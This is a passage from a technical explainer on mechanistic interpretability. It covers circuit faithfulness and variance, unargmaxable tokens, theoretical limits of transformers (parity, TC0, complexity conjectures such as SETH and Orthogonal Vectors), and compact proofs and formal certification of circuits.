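A circuit with high faithfulness may combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit that covered both. A circuit found on addition alone was useless for boxes, and one found on boxes alone worked poorly on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes because it contained parts of both. Averaging over varied prompts can therefore produce a circuit that works on all of them while hiding that the model treats them differently.

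Researchers sometimes infer that two circuits use different mechanisms only because their parts differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in GPT-2 small, sentences testing subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to how people can phrase the task.

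Overlap alone is not enough to support that conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one set of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of words also gave different circuits, so much of the variation seems to come from the search method, which has to choose among connections that do the same job. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small models to use two distinct rules, and the tests distinguished them.

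Changing how common the words are is a smaller change than asking about the eighth object instead of the first, so these results are compatible with Rai's. Some circuits also transfer across larger changes. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head account for most of the subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. They found the circuit using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", and it also worked for sentences with relative clauses and for Wikipedia text.

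Researchers cannot rely on faithfulness to choose the circuit that will work best on new inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared how well circuits of equal size, found by automated methods for the same task, performed that task on held-out prompts. The more faithful circuit sometimes performed worse. For one method, choosing the more faithful circuit in those cases lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

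## When does a network's structure make an output impossible?

A circuit found on some prompts may not work on others, so researchers who rely on circuits have to keep testing. Another kind of argument needs no test prompts because it uses the arrangement of a network's weights or layers to show that no input can produce a particular output.

### Tokens that can never rank first

The last step of a language model is a short calculation. Let h be the residual stream at the last position, just before the network converts it into logits. Each token t has a list of output weights w_t, and in some models a bias b_t, which is a fixed number added to its score. The token's logit is

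z_t = w_t · h + b_t,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Consider a toy model with four tokens, no biases and a stream of only two numbers, h = (x, y).

| Token | Output weights | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2x |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | −x + 2y |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | −x − 2y |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5x |

The fourth list of weights is a mixture of the other three:

w_4 = 0.5 w_1 + 0.25 w_2 + 0.25 w_3, so z_4 = 0.5 z_1 + 0.25 z_2 + 0.25 z_3.

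A weighted average is never larger than the largest number being averaged, so token 4 never has the highest logit on its own. It can tie for the highest only when the other three logits are equal, which happens at h = (0, 0).

If we plot the weights as points, tokens 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle with token 4 inside it. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such a token unargmaxable. They credit David Demeter and colleagues with the general rule that, in models without biases, a token can never rank first if its point lies inside the smallest convex shape containing all the others.

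The argument does not depend on how the earlier layers produced h, so it holds for every prompt and every change to those layers. Token 4 would still never rank first if someone ablated heads or retrained everything except the output weights. No experiment on a circuit supports a claim about such a wide range of prompts and changes.

The structure only prevents token 4 from being the most probable token. If the software samples at random, token 4 can still appear. Its probability is highest near h = (0.23, 0), where it reaches 26%, compared with 37% for token 1. Adding a bias of 3 to token 4's logit allows it to rank first. At h = (0, 0), the other logits are 0 and token 4's is 3, which gives it a probability of 87%.

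With that bias, token 4 ranks first whenever h lies inside the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (2, 3) and (2, −3). No point in this triangle is more than about 3.6 from the origin. If the earlier layers only produce values of h farther out than that, token 4 will never rank first, even though the output weights allow it. Grivas and colleagues point out that once a model has biases, the size of the numbers reaching the last step matters. An analysis of the output weights can therefore prove that a token never ranks first, but not that some prompt will make it rank first.

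### Checking real models

To find out whether token t can rank first, one looks for an h that satisfies

(w_i − w_t) · h + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other token i.

Linear programming is a standard way to find a point that satisfies many inequalities of this kind, or prove that none exists. In the toy model without biases, token 4 beats token 1 only if x < 0. It beats tokens 2 and 3 only if 1.5x > 2y and 1.5x > −2y. Adding these two gives 3x > 0, which contradicts x < 0, so no h satisfies all three conditions.

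Grivas and colleagues used a version that finds the largest ball inside the permitted region. With the bias of 3, the ball is centred at (0.5, 0) with a radius of 1.5. A tiny radius would mean the token ranks first only in a very small region.

This test is slow for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, so the team ran a quicker search first. It starts with h equal to the token's own weights. If another token ranks first there, the search reflects h across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. Once the search finds an h that ranks the token first, that token needs no further testing. The team used linear programming only for the remaining tokens, and assumed that every entry of h lies between −100 and 100.

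| Models tested | Number with tokens that can never rank first |
|---|---|
| Language models, including BERT and GPT-2 | 0 of 7 |
| Helsinki translation models | 13 of 32 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 0 of 82 |
| Bergamot translation models | 0 of 25 |
| FAIR translation models | 0 of 4 |

Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary". A model that can never rank "erecti" first may still write "erection" using other tokens, so even here the impossibility applies to the token, not the word. Grivas and colleagues concluded that most users of these models need not worry.

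The survey dates from 2022, before most of the large models now in use, so its results may not hold for them. It also considered only the top-scoring token. Translation software usually keeps several candidate sentences and compares them at the end, and the team did not determine how that changes the result.

According to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), outsiders can identify these tokens even without seeing the output weights. The logits have one entry per token, but all are computed from the much shorter list h, so they can vary in only as many independent directions as h has numbers. Someone who collects enough outputs can work out those directions and check whether any combination of them puts a given token first.

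The toy model also shows how a limit can come partly from the architecture and partly from the weights. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways, but with two numbers in the stream and no biases, only 12 of those rankings can occur. Grivas and colleagues explain that changing the weights generally changes which rankings are possible but not how many. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that two numbers are still enough for a model to put any token first, for example if all the tokens' weights lie on a circle, so that none is inside the shape formed by the others. Retraining the output weights could therefore let token 4 rank first, but some other rankings would still be impossible.

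### Parity and the influence of one symbol

Some limits hold for every setting of the weights. Researchers often study these limits using parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is demanding because changing any one symbol reverses the right answer.

Michael Hahn examined parity in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). His argument about ordinary attention begins with how much of a head's attention one position can get. Suppose the match between a query and a key always scores between −s and s. Among n positions, the largest possible share is then

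e^s / (n e^−s) = e^(2s) / n.

Changing one symbol therefore changes a head's output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n. If no MLP magnifies a change by more than a fixed factor, the effect is still at most a constant divided by n after a fixed number of layers. The gap between the logits for "odd" and "even" then changes by at most C/n, where C depends on the weights but not on the length of the string.

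If two strings differ in one symbol, a model that answers both correctly needs a positive gap for one and a negative gap for the other, so at least one of the gaps is no larger than C/(2n) in size. If C is 10 and the strings have 1,000 symbols, that gap is at most 0.005, and the chance of sampling the right answer is at most 50.13%. This limit approaches 50% as the strings get longer.

A gap of 0.005 is still enough to determine the output if the software takes the top-scoring token. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed a transformer that gives the top score to the right answer on whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, however long the string is. Its attention averages the symbols to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the number of symbols. The network compares this with i/n at each position i to find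 where i equals k, then uses that position's encoding to determine whether k is odd or even.

Chiang and Cholak also showed how to make the network assign a high probability to its answer. Layer normalisation can rescale the stream so that a tiny difference becomes a large one. This violates Hahn's assumption that no step magnifies a change by more than a fixed factor.

Hahn separately showed that networks with hard attention, in which a head reads only from the position with the highest score, can't compute parity for long strings, however small a gap one accepts. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) cites Hahn's paper among the known limits of transformers and Chiang and Cholak's among the known abilities. The two are compatible because they make different assumptions. Whether transformers can compute parity depends on the type of attention,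 the use of layer normalisation, and whether the right answer has to be likely or only has to rank first.

### Inputs that become indistinguishable

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can erase a shrinking influence entirely. Suppose a head averages over a text of one 0 followed by many 1s. The average is 100/101 (0.99010) with 100 1s and 101/102 (0.99020) with 101 1s. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to 253/256. If nothing else distinguishes the two texts at the last position, every later step gives the same result, and the model cannot report the right number of 1s for both.

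Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Transformers need glasses!* and called it representational collapse. They proved, under certain assumptions about how a model encodes position, that for some pairs of different texts, the streams at the last token become almost identical as the texts get longer. They linked this to language models' mistakes in counting or copying repeated symbols. Breaking up the repetition with other tokens, such as commas, can help keep the streams apart.

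This impossibility implies that the model answers at least one of the two inputs incorrectly, but it doesn't identify which, and the model may well be right about the other. Researchers also have to measure whether a particular model reaches the point of collapse, since other heads may carry information that keeps the two texts distinct.

### What fixed depth rules out

A more general approach compares transformers with logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on 0s and 1s. (These are not the circuits that interpretability researchers look for.) TC0 is the class of problems that logic circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.

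William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that everything a log-precision transformer can compute in one pass is in TC0. In a log-precision transformer, the number of bits in each stored number grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input's length. The result holds because a transformer has the same number of layers regardless of the text's length. Each layer adds, multiplies and compares numbers with few bits, and threshold gates can do each of these operations in a fixed number of steps.

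Membership of TC0 does not rule out parity. Let T_j be 1 if the string contains at least j ones, which a single threshold gate can check. Then

T_1 − T_2 + T_3 − T_4 + …

is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. With three ones, for example, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Threshold gates make all the difference here. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, cites Johan Håstad's proof that a fixed-depth logic circuit with only AND and OR gates needs a number of gates that grows faster than any polynomial to compute parity.

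To show that a transformer cannot do something, one has to find a problem outside TC0, which is hard. Merrill and Sabharwal concluded that log-precision transformers cannot solve every system of linear equations, but only by assuming that L ≠ P, the widely held but unproved belief that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than a logarithmic amount of memory. The theorem that puts transformers in TC0 does not depend on this assumption.

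Few impossibility results of this kind are unconditional. Chukhin describes proving unconditional limits on general computation as far beyond current techniques. Nobody has proved that even one problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs more than a linear number of gates.

TC0 also concerns what happens as inputs grow. For texts up to some fixed length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer in a table. An impossibility result of this type therefore implies that a given network fails on long enough inputs, but it generally does not give the length at which failures begin. It also covers only one pass through the network, and a model can compute more by writing out intermediate steps.

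### Three ways to fail at multiplication

Training may not find a solution even when the architecture can represent one. For example, multiplication belongs to TC0, but small transformers often fail to learn it.

In long multiplication, each digit of the product depends on a running sum. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors a_i and b_j. The running sum for digit k is

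s_k = (sum of a_i b_j over all i + j = k) + the carry from s_(k−1).

The digit is the last digit of s_k, and the rest is the carry. For 47 × 86, s_0 is 7 × 6 = 42, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 4. Then s_1 is 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, which gives 4 and a carry of 8, and s_2 is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so the product is 4,042. With four-digit factors, the running sum for one of the middle digits combines all eight digits of the factors and a carry from further right, so a model has to combine information from many positions to get that digit.

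*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers with ones that had not. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed. Training succeeded when the examples started with the intermediate steps included, and the researchers gradually removed those steps until the model gave the product directly.

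The researchers then found that the successful model's attention heads formed products of pairs of digits at earlier positions and retrieved them later when computing a digit of the answer. The model that failed lacked these long-range connections. When the researchers added a second training objective, predicting the running sum, a transformer learned to multiply without seeing the intermediate steps.

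People who say that transformers cannot multiply may mean any of three things:

- No setting of the architecture's weights multiplies correctly. The successful model refutes this for four-digit numbers.
- Training does not find such weights. This was true of ordinary training in the study but false of the two other methods.
- A particular trained model does not multiply correctly. This was true of the model that failed, and it is compatible with the existence of better weights for the same architecture.

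The failed model's accuracy alone could not have distinguished between these claims. The successful model disproved the first, and comparing the two models' mechanisms suggested why ordinary training got stuck. Adding the extra objective then tested that explanation. Impossibility results about multiplication must also specify what they cover. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026), for example, restricts its bounds to particular mathematical architectures and input distributions.

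### Limits that assumed a false hypothesis

Other impossibility results concern speed. Computing attention directly means comparing every query with every key, which takes about n² steps for n tokens. Researchers have proposed many faster substitutes, including approximations of attention and different architectures such as Mamba. Alman and Yu argue that any model faster by a fixed power of n must fail at some tasks that a transformer can do.

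One task is to find the least similar pair among n documents. Each document has a list of 0s and 1s that records which of ℓ key words it contains, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The cosine is 0, the lowest possible value for such lists, when two documents share no key word. A model that can find the least similar pair can therefore also solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which asks whether any two lists in a collection have no 1 in the same place.

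According to the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, no algorithm solves this problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, even when ℓ is only a suitable multiple of log n. If the conjecture is true, a model that takes n^1.9 steps must give wrong answers for some large collections of documents. Alman and Yu's conclusion holds for any architecture and any weights.

The conjecture's main support used to be the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, or SETH. It concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most k variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. SETH states that for any ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm needs only 2^((1−ε)n) steps. In 2005 Ryan Williams showed that SETH implies the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, and the heart of the argument is short:

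1. Divide the variables into two halves, each of which has 2^(n/2) possible settings.
2. For each setting of a half, write a list with one entry per condition. The entry is 0 if the setting already satisfies the condition and 1 if it doesn't.
3. A list from the first half and a list from the second have no 1 in the same place exactly when the two settings together satisfy every condition.
4. With N = 2^(n/2) lists from each half, a method that finds such a pair in N^(2−ε) steps solves the original problem in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which contradicts SETH.

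In October 2026 OpenAI refuted SETH. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that for every fixed k the new algorithm solves k-SAT in roughly 2^(c n log log n / √(log n)) steps for some constant c. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the algorithm eventually beats any bound of the form 2^((1−ε)n). The algorithm also refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which concerns 3-SAT. Anthropic published its own refutation of ETH, which an internal Claude model had discovered, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

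Fortnow points out that the consequences of these hypotheses may still be true even though the hypotheses failed. The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture follows from SETH but does not imply it. Chukhin reports that the conjecture is still open and that the new algorithms are not known to solve Orthogonal Vectors any faster.

Alman and Yu said that their results could start from either SETH or the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. Their theorem about the least similar pair is stated under either assumption, so it still holds if the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is true. Their theorem about finding a pair that is approximately the most similar is stated only under SETH, although the corollary for the exact version is stated under either.

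They also proved, without needing an assumption, that a transformer with a single attention head can solve Orthogonal Vectors. They set the head's weights so that one document's attention to another is proportional to n^(−3s), where s is the number of key words the two share. They also add an empty document, which contributes nothing to the output but absorbs the attention when every other document shares a key word. With 100 documents and 20 key words, if two documents have no key word in common, the head's output for some document is at least 1/101, or about 0.0099. Otherwise, every output is at most 0.002. An MLP can then check whether any output exceeds a threshold between these values.

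So it remains certain that a transformer can solve Orthogonal Vectors, and it has become less certain that faster models cannot.

The limits on computing attention itself also rest on unproven assumptions. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) assumes SETH to show that several kinds of attention take quadratic time on the hardest inputs. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also assumes SETH, and its proofs use Orthogonal Vectors and the related problem of finding the largest inner product as intermediate steps. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) now describes such limits as consequences of the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture.

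Huang and Chen also show that these limits depend on the range of inputs. The lower bounds apply when d, the number of entries in each query and key, grows with the length of the text. For any fixed d of at least 2, Huang and Chen give an algorithm that approximates attention very closely in about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, apart from slower-growing factors. The exponent is 4/3 when d is 4 and about 1.94 when d is 64, as in GPT-2 small. The claim that attention takes quadratic time is therefore false for every model with a fixed d, at least for long enough texts. But the saving is small when d is 64, and the omitted factors also depend on d, so the algorithm may have no practical use for such models.

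### How much support is left

The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is now less secure than it was. Its best remaining support is that people have tried for decades to find a much faster algorithm and failed. But the same was true of the 3SUM conjecture, which held that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes essentially n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps, in the same month that SETH was refuted. An equally slight improvement for Orthogonal Vectors would refute that conjecture too, but would barely improve faster models' ability to compare documents.

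Several researchers have looked for other assumptions to support these limits. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many limits based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (1990). This hypothesis is that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. It does not restore the argument for quadratic limits. By the four steps above, a faster method for Orthogonal Vectors would give a k-SAT algorithm that takes 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows.

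Brunner and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that resembles SETH but allows each condition to contain any number of variables. The new algorithms do not refute it because they apply only when k is fixed. The four steps work for conditions of any length, so if this hypothesis is true, Orthogonal Vectors still takes essentially quadratic time when the lists may be long, and so does finding the least similar documents when there are many key words. The hypothesis does not by itself cover the short lists in Alman and Yu's theorem. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a different replacement for SETH, based on conditions whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, and derives the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from it.

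Chukhin proved the conjecture without assuming any hypothesis, for fixed-depth logic circuits with only AND and OR gates and for lists whose length is a sufficiently large power of log n. But such circuits also cannot compute parity efficiently, and the proof does not cover networks that can average over many positions, including transformers and most of the faster alternatives to them.

None of this has made any model more capable in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than would fit in any computer's memory. The refutation removed a reason for believing that certain models must fail. Even in September 2026, citing Alman and Yu as proof that no fast model could reliably compare documents would have overstated their result, which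 was conditional.

### Structure without a circuit

Whether these explanations count as mechanistic depends on how fully they describe a network's parts and what those parts do. The explanation of why token 4 never ranks first refers to the output weights, which are real parts of the network, and to how they are arranged. But it doesn't involve a circuit, because the result is the same whichever heads produced h. The fact about averages is the kind Lange would call distinctively mathematical.

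Why a model ended up with such weights is a causal question. Grivas and colleagues found that the affected tokens were mostly rare. Chance also seems to matter, since the quick search left 8, 3 and 366 tokens unresolved in three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in random seed. The slower test showed that all of these tokens could rank first.

Hahn's argument about parity is more mechanistic because it relies on attention heads averaging over positions. It applies to every head with bounded scores, whatever the head is for. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem uses less detail, mainly the number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic. Alman and Yu's limit on faster models uses only the running time. That limit would apply equally to a program with no neurons, so it is hard to see it as explaining how a network works, though it may correctly explain why the network fails.

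Explanations that use less detail cover more networks but are less useful for judging one model. A limit that holds for every setting of an architecture's weights cannot explain why one model gives instructions for a weapon and another with the same architecture refuses. Token 4's limit depends on particular weights, but a harmful answer can take so many forms that ruling out one token prevents very few of them. A proof that a trained model never gives such an answer would have to use that model's weights and cover far more of its computation than the last step.

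## Can a circuit explanation be turned into a proof about every input?

Computer scientists have proved that some trained networks never give a particular output for any input in a given range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speeds and courses of nearby aircraft and advises its own aircraft to turn or carry on. One of the paper's proofs shows that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. The proof covers all of the infinitely many combinations of readings in that range.

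The method works by dividing the problem into cases. The hidden units in these networks compute ReLU(s) = max(0, s), so each either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Consider a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x is positive or zero, the second term is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the output is again x. These two cases prove that the output equals the input for every number. Once we know which units are passing their inputs on, the network is linear, and linear programming can settle that case. But each aircraft network had 300 units, which gives up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues wrote software that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and it could ignore many units.

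Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method is fast for every network. GPT-2 small has 36,864 units in its MLPs alone, and these units use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so their behavior can't be divided into linear cases.

The proofs about the aircraft networks did not require knowing what any unit was for. Interpretability researchers hope that knowing what the parts do would make proofs much shorter, and therefore possible for larger networks.

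### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could also run every one and compare their proofs with the models' actual results.

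They first worked out how the models do the task. From the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Given 5, 40, 41 and 12, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. It then copies what it attends to into the output, so 41 gets the highest logit. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

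To turn this account into a proof, the team wrote programs that read a model's weights and calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. For each program, they proved a theorem that the bound is correct for any model with this architecture. The proof consists of the theorem and a record of the calculation, and the team measured its length by the amount of computation.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average of what it attends to, so it needs to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the example above, these are sequences containing 41, 12 and either 5 or 40. If the model gets all of those right, it must also get the mixed sequence right. The shorter proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input.

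The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For instance, because attention depends mainly on a number's size, a proof can cover all sufficiently small numbers at once by assuming the worst case among them.

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2^47 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
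| Also group the small numbers and bound some parts separately | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, without a refinement for adding bounds | 34.9% | 2^21 |

Taking the minimum of each part of a model separately is a common way to lose accuracy. Suppose one part adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the last number is odd and 10 when it is even, while another part adds 10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. Together they always add 10, but the sum of their separate minimums guarantees only 0. The refinement avoids this by moving the predictable portion of the second part into the first before taking the minimum.

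Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, of which 100 were variants of the shortest kind. Some of these gave a lower bound on accuracy of almost zero. Proofs of similar length gave better bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely, meaning that the head's attention depended more purely on a number's size. The bound is a stricter test of an explanation than the usual faithfulness score, because Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take the most damaging values instead of their average values. They call this pessimal ablation.

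A lower bound on accuracy is weaker than a claim that the model never fails. With a bound of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on up to 790,000 sequences. The models actually got about 13,000 wrong on average, so no explanation could have proved that a typical one never fails. The bound also assumes that all sequences are equally likely, so it wouldn't guarantee high accuracy for someone whose inputs came mostly from the other 4.7%. However, the model is guaranteed to be right on every sequence that the proof counts as correct.

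A proof that runs the model on every input checks the most cases but gives the least explanation. Similarly, a list of the causes of every birth in London would not show why boys kept outnumbering girls. A short proof has to give a reason that applies to many inputs. This is partly why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising approach to explanation.

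### How small errors defeat a proof

The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues found that replacing the whole product with a simple approximation caused only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

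A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a circuit guarantees that the right answer's logit is 3 higher than the wrong one's, and ten unexplained parts each add or subtract 0.5. If k of them subtract, the final margin is

3 + 0.5 × (10 − k) − 0.5 × k = 8 − k.

In the worst case, all ten parts subtract and the margin is −2, so the circuit can't be used to prove which answer wins. But the margin is negative in only 11 of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of signs, the one where all ten parts subtract and the ten where nine do. In another 45, exactly eight parts subtract and the answers tie. If each sign were an independent fair coin toss, the wrong answer would win about 1% of the time.

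If the unexplained part is split more finely, into a hundred pieces that each add or subtract 0.05, the worst case is still −2, but the chance of a negative margin falls to about one in seven billion.

The input determines the signs, so they are not really coin tosses. If all ten parts responded to capital letters, for example, they might all subtract whenever the text was in capitals. Someone trying to break the model would look for such inputs. But there may be no input on which nine parts subtract. In that case the model would never give the wrong answer, even though this argument cannot prove it. To prove it, researchers would need to understand how the leftover parts depend on one another, not just how large each one is.

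### Circuits that match across a region

One way to make the task easier is to prove something about a small region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in image classifiers. They start with an image and consider every image that differs from it by no more than a set amount. Let f(z) be the network's output for an image z, and f_C(z) the output of the circuit with everything outside it fixed at chosen values. They certify that

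‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where δ is the largest difference they are willing to accept. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same image and give the combined network to existing verification software. The software looks for a proof that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

They built each circuit by starting with the whole network and removing neurons or filters one at a time, as long as the circuit still matched the network. They checked the match on sampled images in one version and used the software to prove it across the region in the other.

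| Images | Sampled circuits that matched across the whole region | Certified circuits that did | Average time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The sampling method took less than a second. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 for the colour photographs, so a few missing components seem to account for many of the failures.

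The team also certified circuits against changes to the rest of the network. They kept the image fixed and let the components outside the circuit take any values they could have for images in a region. This addresses the problem that zero ablation and average ablation can give different answers. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by those two kinds of ablation passed, depending on the images.

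A certificate of this kind lets researchers transfer a guarantee from the circuit to the network. If each logit in the circuit is always within 0.5 of the network's, and the circuit always puts "stop sign" at least 3 ahead, then the network always puts it at least 2 ahead. But the certificates only establish that the circuit and the network agree, and they could agree on a wrong answer. The certificates also cover only small regions around particular images, and the networks are much smaller than current language models.

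*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that its method would return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset researchers use to find circuits. This makes the circuit less likely to be an accident of the examples in that dataset, but it does not guarantee that the circuit will match the network on a new input.

### Two heads with the same label

For language models, certificates of this sort mostly concern single attention heads. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had classified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer as Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and asked whether the position to which each head attended most would stay the same if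 every number in the sentence's embeddings shifted slightly. (Embeddings are the lists of numbers that encode the tokens at the start of the network.)

| Largest shift | Head 10 certified | Head 1 certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

Heads 1 and 10 are less alike than their shared label suggests. At the smallest shift, the certificate held for head 10 on all 60 sentences but for head 1 on only one. Some of this difference was visible without a certificate, since head 1 attended to the expected position on only 36 of the 60 original sentences.

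Part of the method shows how a proof can rule out a worst case by using a known relationship between values. Suppose calculations show that an attention head gives the first of three tokens between 0.5 and 0.7 of its attention, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But attention shares always add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the shares must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first token therefore always gets the most attention. The ten unexplained parts in the earlier example had no such relationship connecting them.

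These certificates provide very little information about other prompts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement. A region of size 0.0005 around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence. The result is better understood as a guarantee about small internal changes than about what users might type. In a smaller model, BERT-tiny, however, the team used regions that contained five paraphrases of a sentence and mixtures of their embeddings. They could certify one head's main target in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and the other head's in 0% to 57%.

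A stable head also isn't necessarily important. In a toy model with two heads, the one whose attention changed least contributed little, because the task required the heads to respond to the input. Over 20 training runs, the model's accuracy under deliberately chosen disturbances was 84.5% when the team used the certificates to decide which head to remove, compared with 78.5% when they used a standard measure of sensitivity.

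The results for the first layer follow from calculation alone. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers by a linear function and add an allowance for the error. They estimate that error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They could instead derive the allowance mathematically, but in one test the derived allowance was at least 75 times as large. They searched for violations in 450 combinations of input and shift size and found none. They describe all their certified results as sound, but a bound that depends on sampling is a well-tested estimate, not a proof.

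The same reservation applies to their results for the whole of GPT-2 small. When they compared only the 20 most likely next tokens, they certified that the top one would stay on top for 45 of 50 prompts. When they included the rest of the vocabulary, this fell to 20 prompts.

### When the explanation describes a stand-in

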